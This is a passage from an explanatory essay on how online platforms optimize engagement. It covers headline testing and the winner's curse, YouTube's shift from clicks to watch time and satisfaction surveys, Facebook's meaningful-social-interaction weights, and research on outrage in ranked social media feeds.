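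A publisher can benefit from testing without knowing any of this, by keeping whichever package wins. In one test that Robertson and colleagues print, four headlines promoted a story about a little girl's answer to a question about cartoons. Their click rates ranged from 0.66% to 1.10%, so the best headline drew two-thirds more clicks than the worst. Some of that difference was probably luck, but the difference is far larger than the effect of adding or removing one negative word. Testing whole packages can find combinations of subject, phrasing and image that no list of useful words would suggest.

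### Pictures for films and videos

Netflix uses a similar method for the artwork shown with each title, but tailors the choice to each viewer instead of looking for one winner for everyone. It uses a contextual bandit, a bandit algorithm that uses information about each person, such as what they have watched, to choose which option to try.

Suppose a film is partly a romance and partly a comedy, and half of its potential viewers prefer each genre. These numbers are invented:

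| | Picture of the couple | Picture of the comedian |
|---|---|---|
| Play rate among fans of romance | 3% | 1% |
| Play rate among fans of comedy | 1% | 3% |
| Play rate among everyone | 2% | 2% |

An ordinary A/B test would find no difference between the pictures. A contextual bandit would learn to show the couple to fans of romance and the comedian to fans of comedy, which raises the overall rate to 3% without a new picture. If the comedian is in half of the film, the picture has helped some people find a film they will enjoy. But if the comedian appears for only two minutes, the algorithm has found the misleading picture that works best on each group.

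One way to discourage misleading pictures is to measure what happens after the click. YouTube lets creators test several thumbnails for the same video and judges them by watch time. This follows the change that YouTube had already made in its own recommendations, from rewarding clicks to rewarding time spent watching. In another invented example, YouTube shows two thumbnails 100,000 times each:

| | Click rate | Average viewing after a click | Total watch time |
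|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail A | 6% | 2 minutes | 12,000 minutes |
| Thumbnail B | 4% | 4 minutes | 16,000 minutes |

A thumbnail that wins on clicks can lose on watch time if it promises something that is not in the video, because many viewers will leave quickly. But a misleading thumbnail can still win on watch time if the video keeps people waiting for the promised moment. The two measures may also reward different material. A study of language and attention, described in the American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged*, found that what holds people's attention is not always what first attracts it.

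### How the best find grows with the search

Upworthy commonly required its editors to write 25 headlines for a story, according to Robertson and colleagues. Editors then chose the most promising for testing, and the average test compared 4.31 of them. A publisher's gain from considering more candidates can be roughly estimated.

Suppose the true click rates of all the headlines that someone might write for a story follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 1.5% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. About two-thirds of the headlines then have rates between 1.2% and 1.8%. If a publisher draws *N* headlines at random and can identify the best one perfectly, the expected click rate of that headline is

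best of *N* = 1.5% + 0.3 × *m*(*N*),

where *m*(*N*) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *N* draws exceeds the average.

| Candidates | *m*(*N*) | Expected click rate of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.8% |
| 25 | 1.97 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.0% |

Testing more candidates always yields a better best result on average, but further gains require many more candidates. Going from 4 candidates to 25 adds almost 0.3 points, and going from 1,000 to a million adds about 0.5.

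The reason is that the best of *N* candidates is usually close to the level that only one candidate in *N* exceeds. In a normal distribution, the share of candidates more than *z* standard deviations above the average falls roughly in proportion to e^(−*z*²/2). Setting this equal to 1/*N* and solving for *z* gives

*z* ≈ √(2 ln *N*).

The approximation is somewhat too high, giving 5.3 for a million candidates when the true figure is 4.9, but it shows why progress is slow. The logarithm of *N* grows slowly, and its square root grows even more slowly.

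Upworthy's process of writing 25 headlines and testing four was better than writing only four, but not as good as testing all 25. The extra headlines would have been no help if editors couldn't tell which ones would do well, and testing four would have matched testing all 25 only if they had always shortlisted the best one. The mixed record of professional advice suggests that their judgment was well short of perfect.

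The number of available viewers also limits testing. At 3,600 impressions per headline, comparing 25 headlines takes 90,000 impressions and comparing 1,000 takes 3.6 million. Comparing a million would take 3.6 billion, almost seven times as many as Upworthy used in all its tests. Language models can now write headlines in bulk, but a publisher could not show readers that many candidates. It would need another model to predict which ones are worth testing, much as a recommender scores posts before showing any of them.

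### Why the winner looks better than it is

When a publisher tests headlines, the click rates it measures depend partly on who happened to see each one. The headline with the highest measured rate is likely to be good, but it is also likely to have been lucky, since an equally good headline with bad luck would not have won. Its click rate will therefore usually fall when it is shown to the whole audience. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

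If a headline gets 3,600 impressions and has a true click rate of 1.5%, chance typically moves its measured rate by about 0.2 percentage points. If true rates vary across headlines with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, measured rates have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.36 points. On average, only 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.2²), or 69%, of the winner's apparent advantage over an average headline is real.

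| Candidates | True rate of the best headline | Measured rate of the test's winner | True rate of the test's winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.81% | 1.87% | 1.76% |
| 25 | 2.09% | 2.21% | 1.99% |
| 1,000 | 2.47% | 2.67% | 2.31% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.96% | 3.25% | 2.71% |

The winner of a test with 25 candidates appears to get clicks from 2.21% of viewers but will really get them from about 1.99%. It is also worse on average than the best candidate, because the test sometimes picks the wrong one. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, from 0.11 percentage points with 4 to 0.54 with a million. Anyone who compared the measured click rates of those two winners would think the larger search had added about 1.4 points, when the true gain was just under 1.0. To support a claim that a stronger search found something more potent, the winner must therefore be measured again on people who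 were not in the original test.

Upworthy's practice probably made the overstatement worse. Its editors did not calculate in advance how many viewers a test needed, and they could end it whenever they liked. Someone who watches the counts and stops when one package is clearly ahead will sometimes stop during a lucky streak. The dashboard's "significance" figure was a changing, custom calculation that compared a package with earlier ones on the same page, not a measure of statistical significance.

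### When the curve flattens and when it takes off

These results depend heavily on the bell curve, particularly its upper tail, where the exceptional headlines are. Two distributions can have the same average and standard deviation but very different tails.

In one hypothetical case, every click rate between 0.98% and 2.02% is equally likely, and 2.02% is the ceiling. In the other, click rates have a heavy tail, which means that exceptional results are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. These rates follow a Pareto distribution, often used to describe wealth, with a minimum of about 1.25%. The table gives the true click rate of the best candidate in each case.

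| Candidates | With a ceiling | Bell curve | With a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.81% | 1.81% | 1.80% |
| 25 | 1.98% | 2.09% | 2.40% |
| 1,000 | 2.02% | 2.47% | 4.38% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.02% | 2.96% | 13.6% |

If headlines' rates have a ceiling, testing 25 candidates gets a publisher close to the best possible rate, and testing more gains little. If the rates have a heavy tail, each tenfold increase in candidates raises the best rate by about 46% once the search is large enough, so a very large search finds headlines that do far better than any in a small one. A publisher that compared only four headlines at a time could not tell the two cases apart, because their expected results differ by only about 0.01 points.

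Upworthy's tests had the same limitation. Click rates across all the headlines that Robertson and colleagues studied were skewed, with a median of 1.07%, 99% of headlines below 6%, and a maximum of 14.89%. But these figures mix different stories and days, and they include luck. The 14.89% rate may have come from an extraordinary story that people would have clicked on under almost any headline. Measuring the tail for headlines would require testing hundreds of them on one story with large audiences.

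In the work on concreteness, headlines that withheld too much lost clicks, which is evidence of a limit on how much a headline can usefully withhold. This doesn't rule out exceptional headlines that work in some other way.

Click rates may also change while the search continues. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's later stories drew fewer clicks than its earlier ones. By their estimate, a story published one standard deviation later had about 27% lower odds of a click, while a one-standard-deviation difference in the share of negative words changed the odds by only 1.5%. They suggest that the site's clickbait was most effective when it was new to readers. However, Upworthy could not assign publication dates at random, and its page layout changed over the same period, so reader fatigue may explain only part of the decline.

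## From clicks to watch time to survey answers

A search for better headlines or videos can only improve whatever its designers measure. The largest platforms have changed that measure several times. Each change removed some material that had scored well despite having little value to viewers, but creators and ranking models then raised scores in other ways.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

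In 2008, YouTube showed everyone the same page of popular videos, and few people watched them. The personalized recommendations that followed relied heavily on clicks. In the 2021 post *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow illustrates the problem with relying on clicks by describing an imaginary tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail advertise footage, finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match, and has to try several more videos before finding the footage. A system that counts clicks scores this visit higher than one in which the fan finds the footage immediately. In the 2012 post *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube mentioned that relying on clicks had also rewarded the cruder trick of putting cleavage in thumbnails.

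YouTube began ranking suggested videos by watch time on March 15, 2012, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, and extended the change to search later that year. The system now favored videos that increased a viewer's total watch time, including time spent on whatever they watched next. A viewer who left the bedroom commentary after ten seconds added almost nothing to its score.

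Views immediately fell by 20%, but Goodrow found that as many people as before were visiting the site and that they were watching for longer. By May, average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. If total viewing had stayed level, a 20% drop in views would have raised the average by only a quarter, so the rest of the increase came from people watching more in total. The switch probably doesn't explain all of the increase, and other changes during the year may have contributed.

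### How a model predicts watch time

To rank videos by watch time, YouTube has to estimate it before a viewer clicks. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how the company did this. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) quotes the paper's ranking objective as "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression". The estimate therefore has to cover both the chance of a click and how long the viewer watches afterward.

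The method adapts logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click, which is the number of impressions that lead to a click divided by the number that don't. YouTube's engineers changed how much each training example counts. As *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* sets out, an impression without a click has a weight of 1, and an impression with a click has a weight equal to the time the person watched. The model therefore learns

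odds = total time watched / impressions without a click.

Dividing the top and bottom by the total number of impressions gives

odds = *E*(*T*) / (1 − *p*),

where *E*(*T*) is the average watch time per impression and *p* is the click rate. When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is close to 1, and the odds are close to the expected watch time. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) gives this derivation with a click rate of about 1%. For example, suppose that 1,000 people see a thumbnail, and 10 of them click and watch for 300 seconds each. The true average is 3 seconds per impression. The model learns 3,000/990, or 3.03 seconds, which is only 1% too high.

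The shortcut fails when most impressions lead to a view. If *p* is 0.9, the odds are ten times the true average, and if every video plays automatically, the formula divides by zero. *SWaT* (2024) makes this objection for short-video apps, which need other ways to predict watch time.

Covington and colleagues call their model's task a "surrogate problem" because predicting what someone will watch is only a stand-in for making good recommendations. They found that the choice of surrogate had an outsized effect on A/B test results and was very hard to evaluate in advance. In one case, where the model learned to predict each user's next video, the most accurate prediction for someone who had just searched for Taylor Swift was a video from that page of search results. A homepage that repeats the user's last search is a poor set of recommendations, so the engineers withheld some of the information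 that made this prediction possible. They could spot and fix this failure because the homepage was obviously bad, but a feed that people watch for too long would look like a success.

### What watch time rewarded

Creators adapted quickly. Some told YouTube they were shortening their videos so more viewers would reach the end, while others were lengthening them to collect more minutes. YouTube warned in a 2012 post that both tactics could backfire, because it was optimizing for the length of the whole visit and viewers might abandon a video that dragged.

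Watch time does favor longer videos, though, because people tend to spend more time on them whether or not they like them more. Engineers call this duration bias. Someone who gives up five minutes into a 20-minute video about fixing a tap adds more watch time than someone who fixes the tap with a three-minute video. *SWaT* describes several attempts to correct for this bias.

Watch time also rewarded content that people could not easily stop watching. Goodrow admits he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. Critics inside and outside the company said that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos (Bergen and Shaw, 2019, *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*).

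In 2015, YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. The tabloid videos had therefore done well on watch time while slightly reducing it in the long run.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

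In late 2017, Facebook users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before, according to Metz in CNN Business. They were also watching a lot of professionally made video, and the company cited research that such passive consumption was bad for well-being. In early 2018, Facebook reorganized its News Feed around a measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, use internal documents to describe Facebook's point system. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

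MSI penalized passive video, which the time-spent metric had favored. Before adjustments, a video with 1,000 likes and no comments would score 1,000 points, while a post with 100 likes and 60 significant comments would score 1,900. The post's score would be the same whether the commenters were consoling its author or insulting each other.

That fall, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that his company's most divisive material was spreading best. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had reason to complain, but Facebook's data scientists also concluded that publishers and political parties were shifting toward outrage.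 One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. The parties gave this explanation themselves and may have found it convenient to blame an algorithm. In Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period followed clashes over Catalan independence, which alone could have caused the increase.

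Other exploits of Facebook's feed ranking did not rely on outrage. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that a comment consisting of a single period counted for as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed. Facebook also gave live video a weight of up to 600 to encourage its use, and this helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Penalties often failed to stop such posts because scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored in the hundreds, but a few scored as much as a billion, and halving that score still left the post at the top of the feed.

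Facebook revised the weights of the emoji reactions several times. The table gives their value in likes, according to Merrill and Oremus.

| | 2017 | 2018 | Early 2020 | From September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Angry" | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "Love" and "sad" | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Users clicked the angry reaction 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even if each counted as five likes, angry reactions would have carried only about 3% as much total weight as likes, so they made a large difference only to posts that attracted many of them. After Facebook set their weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on the site did not change.

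Users' opinions of the new feed were mixed. Facebook repeatedly surveyed people in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had gotten worse. But in a randomized comparison that year, MSI ranking increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and a survey of 100,000 people found no effect on general well-being. The randomized results are better evidence about the ranking change itself, because users' opinions also respond to everything else Facebook does in a year. These results suggest that the change had close to zero average effect on satisfaction, but it could still have seriously harmed political discussion in particular places.

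### Asking people what they thought

Asking people whether they value what they watch is more direct than inferring it from clicks or watch time. According to Bergen and Shaw, YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys along with likes, dislikes and shares. Goodrow describes a measure called valued watch time, which counts only the time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars.

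Few people answer these surveys, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict how any viewer would rate any video. Each training example pairs a rating with information about the viewer, the video and the visit, and the model learns which combinations tend to go with high ratings. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data and checks the predictions against them.

A simple way to use the prediction is to multiply a video's expected watch time by its chance of a high rating. These figures are invented, and YouTube has not published how it combines the two:

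| | Expected watch time | Chance of four or five stars | Expected valued watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 10 minutes | 30% | 3 minutes |
| Video B | 5 minutes | 80% | 4 minutes |

Ranking by watch time puts A first, and ranking by valued watch time puts B first.

These predictions inherit any bias in who answers. Platforms show surveys to a random sample of users, which avoids some of the bias in likes and comments, but people still decide whether to respond. Suppose half of a video's viewers are satisfied, and satisfied viewers answer 3% of surveys while dissatisfied ones answer 1%. Three-quarters of the answers will then be positive. A model trained on them will overestimate satisfaction, and collecting more answers in the same way won't fix this.

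Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said it is hard to get anything but a four or five on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is such an easy standard to meet that it barely separates decent posts from excellent ones. YouTube has tried a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. Companies can also choose a question for the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

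Even an unbiased survey provides little information about any one person, who may answer only a handful in a year. The model has to predict the missing answers from those of similar people and from behavior, including the clicks and viewing that the survey was meant to correct. One platform told the workshop that the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be no relationship. Some of the error arises because a person may rate the same video differently on another day.

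A correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers greatly reduces what a search can gain. Suppose both follow a bell curve, and a platform picks the best of 1,000 videos by predicted rating. The winner's prediction will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, but its actual rating will be only 0.2 × 3.2, or about 0.6, above average. Predictions this weak can still be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

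The new exploit was content that satisfies viewers while misleading them. Goodrow notes that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Bergen and Shaw cite Stanford researcher Becca Lewis, who found that recent videos on a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Satisfaction surveys can identify some exploits of attention, because people may regret the time they spent, but they are much worse at identifying exploits of judgment, because someone who believes a false claim has no reason to give it a low rating. YouTube therefore added a measure that didn't depend on viewers' approval. It pays people to judge whether videos are authoritative or come close to breaking its rules, and it trains a model to extend their judgments to the rest of the site. After YouTube began demoting these borderline videos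 in 2019, the time Americans spent watching recommended ones from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

### "Not interested" buttons and return visits

Platforms also let people say what they don't want. This feedback is informative, but few people give it. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube and found that 44% did not know about its "Not interested" button. Those who knew about it rated its effectiveness 3.4 out of 5 on average. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, no more than a few percent of users use any feed control other than following accounts.

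A model can use negative signals on some posts to predict them for others, as it does with survey answers. At Facebook, negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones, but a model trained partly on them to predict dislike raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut inflammatory viral content by 8% to 10%. Groups of users can also exploit negative signals by reporting or disliking posts to bury them. Some platforms limit how much these signals count or give less weight to users who seem to abuse them.

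Some companies try to optimize for retention, or how reliably people keep coming back over months. This penalizes content that raises activity today but drives people away later, such as the clickbait in Facebook's two-year comparison. To rank individual posts, companies still need early behavior that predicts whether people will return. Staff at several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that actions requiring more effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, are more valuable for retention than a like. Retention is also an imperfect proxy for satisfaction, since students who would pay to make TikTok disappear still opened it regularly.

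Satisfaction is hard to use in the tests that decide which changes to keep. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A test needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. Platforms record clicks and viewing time for every user without asking. A company can therefore keep many changes that slightly increase engagement without noticing that each also makes people slightly less satisfied.

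### What platforms say they optimize now

YouTube still emphasizes satisfaction. In 2025, Search Engine Journal quoted Todd Beaupré, who works on its recommendations, as saying the company wants to know how viewers "feel about the time they're spending". *YouTube Satisfaction Signals* (2026), by OutlierKit, a company that sells tools to video makers, says YouTube's help page lists surveys, likes, dislikes and "not interested" feedback among its main signals, along with viewing and search history. It adds that YouTube has never published the signals' weights.

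Meta says it predicts how likely a person is to comment on a post and how likely the post is to start a conversation, and combines these predictions with answers to "worth your time" surveys. The interactions that MSI rewarded therefore still count, but Meta's description doesn't specify how much. It would fit a system that gave surveys 1% of the total weight or one that gave them 50%.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has disputed YouTube's claims and argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being. Between July 2020 and May 2021, volunteers for Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* flagged 3,362 videos they regretted watching, and 71% of the reports were about videos that YouTube had recommended. Recommendations account for a large share of all viewing on YouTube, so this figure doesn't show that recommended videos were worse than those people found for themselves.

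### Repairing the measure or serving growth

These changes could be seen as a series of repairs. YouTube found that ranking by clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails, so it switched to watch time. When watch time rewarded videos that people regretted watching, it asked viewers for ratings. Both companies also accepted losses. YouTube lost a fifth of its views in 2012, and Mark Zuckerberg warned in 2018 that prioritizing "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) would reduce the time people spent on Facebook, which it did.

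Companies may also have changed their measures when the change helped them grow. The YouTube post that complained about cleavage thumbnails began by saying that YouTube had "a lot of growing to do" to compete with television, and it promised creators more revenue. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, point out that longer visits, unlike clicks, create more room for advertising. Zheng, Chen and Niu (2025), who work at the streaming service Tubi, say in *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* that longer watch time leads to more revenue. Facebook introduced MSI when comments were falling and some staff feared that people would eventually leave. In tests that August, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day.

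Both explanations can be true of the same decision, as Gamba and colleagues say of YouTube's switch. The explanations lead to different predictions only when a repair would require the company to give up something it wants. Facebook faced such a choice in 2020 over a part of MSI that boosted posts likely to attract comments and shares as people passed them on. Removing the boost from political and health posts had reduced false content, and the company's integrity team wanted to extend the change to other posts. According to an internal memo described by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

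This favors the growth explanation, although it is one decision, known through leaked documents. Facebook later reduced the weight of predicted comments and shares for political posts more broadly. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said the downsides of engagement measures outweighed their benefits for such topics. By then, the company was also facing heavy criticism over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and users had said in its surveys that they wanted less politics.

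## Outrage and engagement ranking

A feed can fill with angry posts in three ways. People may react more to angry posts than to other posts, a ranker that learns from reactions may show angry posts to more people, and authors who notice which posts do well may write more of them.

These mechanisms can't be told apart by the number of likes on a post. Suppose an angry post gets 200 likes and a calm one gets 100. If 10,000 people saw each post, readers were twice as likely to like the angry one. If 20,000 people saw the angry post and 10,000 saw the calm one, readers were equally likely to like either, and the angry post got more likes because the ranker showed it to more people. In both cases, an author who looks only at the totals will conclude that anger attracts more likes.

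### What people react to

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) report in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that people are substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, an effect much stronger than that of emotional language.

*Morality in the anthropocene* compares extreme moral content online to a superstimulus. People tend to feel more outraged by immoral acts they learn about online than by those they witness in person, which suggests that the online ones are worse. Most people rarely see serious cruelty in person, but a platform can select existing examples from whatever millions of users have filmed or described.

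How anger affects engagement depends on the subject and on how people can respond. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, notes that wording that combines moral judgment with emotion can help posts spread, though the effect varies by issue. In Upworthy's headline tests, angry words had no clear effect on clicks.

### Two feeds for the same person

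A feed full of angry posts may only reflect whom the user chose to follow, even if people do react more to anger. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, accounted for this by comparing two feeds for the same person at the same moment. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. On average, two or three tweets appeared in both feeds.

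Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy its author was and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility toward the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about each side. Some people took part more than once, giving 1,730 pairs of feeds. The table shows some of the differences between the ranked and chronological feeds, in standard deviations.

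| | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers want to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers want to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

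A standard deviation here measures how much chronological feeds differ from one user to another. In the chronological feeds, 8.5% of tweets expressed hostility toward the other side, compared with 11.6% in the ranked feeds. That is a relative increase of more than a third, but only about one extra hostile tweet in every 32.

Readers felt slightly more of all four emotions with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets' text independently, and its labels broadly matched the readers' judgments of the tweets.

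The comparison measures the effect of Twitter's whole ranking system, including parts unrelated to engagement. Elon Musk's account gained far more from the ranking than any other. The newsletter Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit may also understate the effect if authors had already learned to write angrier tweets because ranking rewarded them, since those tweets would appear in the chronological feeds too.

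### Whether users want these posts

Finding more anger in the ranked feed does not prove that the ranking exploited anyone. A reader may follow a columnist mainly for her angriest tweets but have no way to follow only those. A ranker that picks out those tweets gives this reader what they would have chosen.

To test this, Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown on Twitter. They scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1. The average was 0.51 for the chronological feed and 0.53 for the ranked one. For political tweets, the average was 0.52 in the chronological feed and 0.47 in the ranked one. Users valued the ranked political tweets less, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the site. But an average of 0.47 is about halfway between indifference and a yes,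 so users rejected fewer than half of these tweets.

The researchers also simulated a feed from these answers by ranking each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference, breaking ties at random, and keeping the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the simulated feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship, and less hostility overall. However, nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the feed included fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents.

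Ranking tweets by what people say they want therefore spares them insults, but people can still enjoy insults aimed at others. When Milli and colleagues broke ties by putting the less hostile tweet first, readers saw much less hostility toward the other side without seeing more tweets from their own. Readers had only three possible answers, so ties were common and the rule applied often. A platform would choose from thousands of posts rather than twenty, so it might find more civil posts from political opponents that users would be glad to see.

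In a more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values instead of individual posts. In the fall of 2024, they surveyed 715 American users of X about the importance of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. They used a language model to identify the same values in posts from accounts each person followed. The values in those posts matched the person's own fairly well (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values that X's ranking favored correlated negatively with the person's own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a second study found a slight positive match for Republicans.

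This is evidence that the ranking doesn't match what many users say they care about, but it does not measure outrage. A post praising tradition can be calm, and someone who says tradition matters little to them may still enjoy reading it.

### How likes teach authors to express outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues examined whether people learn from the reactions to their posts. They defined moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, along with blame or a wish to punish. They trained software on 26,000 labeled tweets to recognize outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from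 a plane.

When likes and shares for a person's outraged tweets doubled, the person posted 2% to 3% more outraged tweets on the next day they tweeted. The estimate adjusts for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

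People whose networks were more politically extreme expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and responded less to likes. They may have learned from their feeds what was normal. But outraged people may also choose to follow more extreme accounts, and these records cannot show which came first.

Brady and colleagues ran an experiment with 120 people on a simulated version of Twitter. Participants first read 12 tweets from their new network. Half of the participants saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the other half saw none. Everyone then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. Outraged tweets earned more likes on average.

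On their first choice, people who had read the outraged feed favored the outraged tweet by about five to one, while those who had read the neutral feed favored the neutral tweet by less than two to one. Both groups then chose outrage more often as the likes came in, and the increase was larger in the neutral-feed group.

In another experiment, Brady and colleagues gave participants who had read the neutral feed more likes for neutral tweets, and those participants learned to choose them. People can therefore learn to post whatever earns approval. If they learn to post outrage on real platforms, it is because outrage gets more approval there, through readers' reactions, the way posts are ranked, or both.

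A ranker could affect this learning by determining how many people see a post, which limits how many likes it can get, and by choosing which posts an author reads as examples. Neither the tweet records nor the experiments compared different rankings, so the size of this effect is unknown. The experiments also rewarded people only for likes, but real users may care about being accurate or keeping their friends.

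### Turning hostility up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied how hostile posts affect readers by changing how many appeared in participants' X feeds. They did this without the company's help, using a browser extension that rearranged posts as the feed loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. Before the intervention, about 11% of the posts participants saw met this standard.

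In the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the study. After three days with their normal feed, some people spent a week with hostile posts pushed far down. Others got a feed with extra hostile posts that agreed with their own politics. Each group had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
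|---|---|---|
| Participants, including the comparison group | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party afterward (0 to 100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The changes in warmth are small, and their confidence intervals nearly include zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare them to about three years of the long-term change in how Americans feel about the other party. That is a lot for one week, but the final survey came only a day after the experiment ended, so the change may not have lasted. The effects on anger and sadness appeared in questions placed within the feed but were no longer detectable in the final survey.

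Removing almost all of the hostile posts changed people's feelings by about as much as adding a modest number, so doubling the hostile posts might not double the effect. It is also hard to know which parts of the posts mattered, because a post had to express several of the eight attitudes to count as hostile.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

While Piccardi and colleagues changed one part of the feed, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's entire ranked feed with its chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

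For people who had started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching did not measurably polarize their feelings about the two parties or change which party they identified with.

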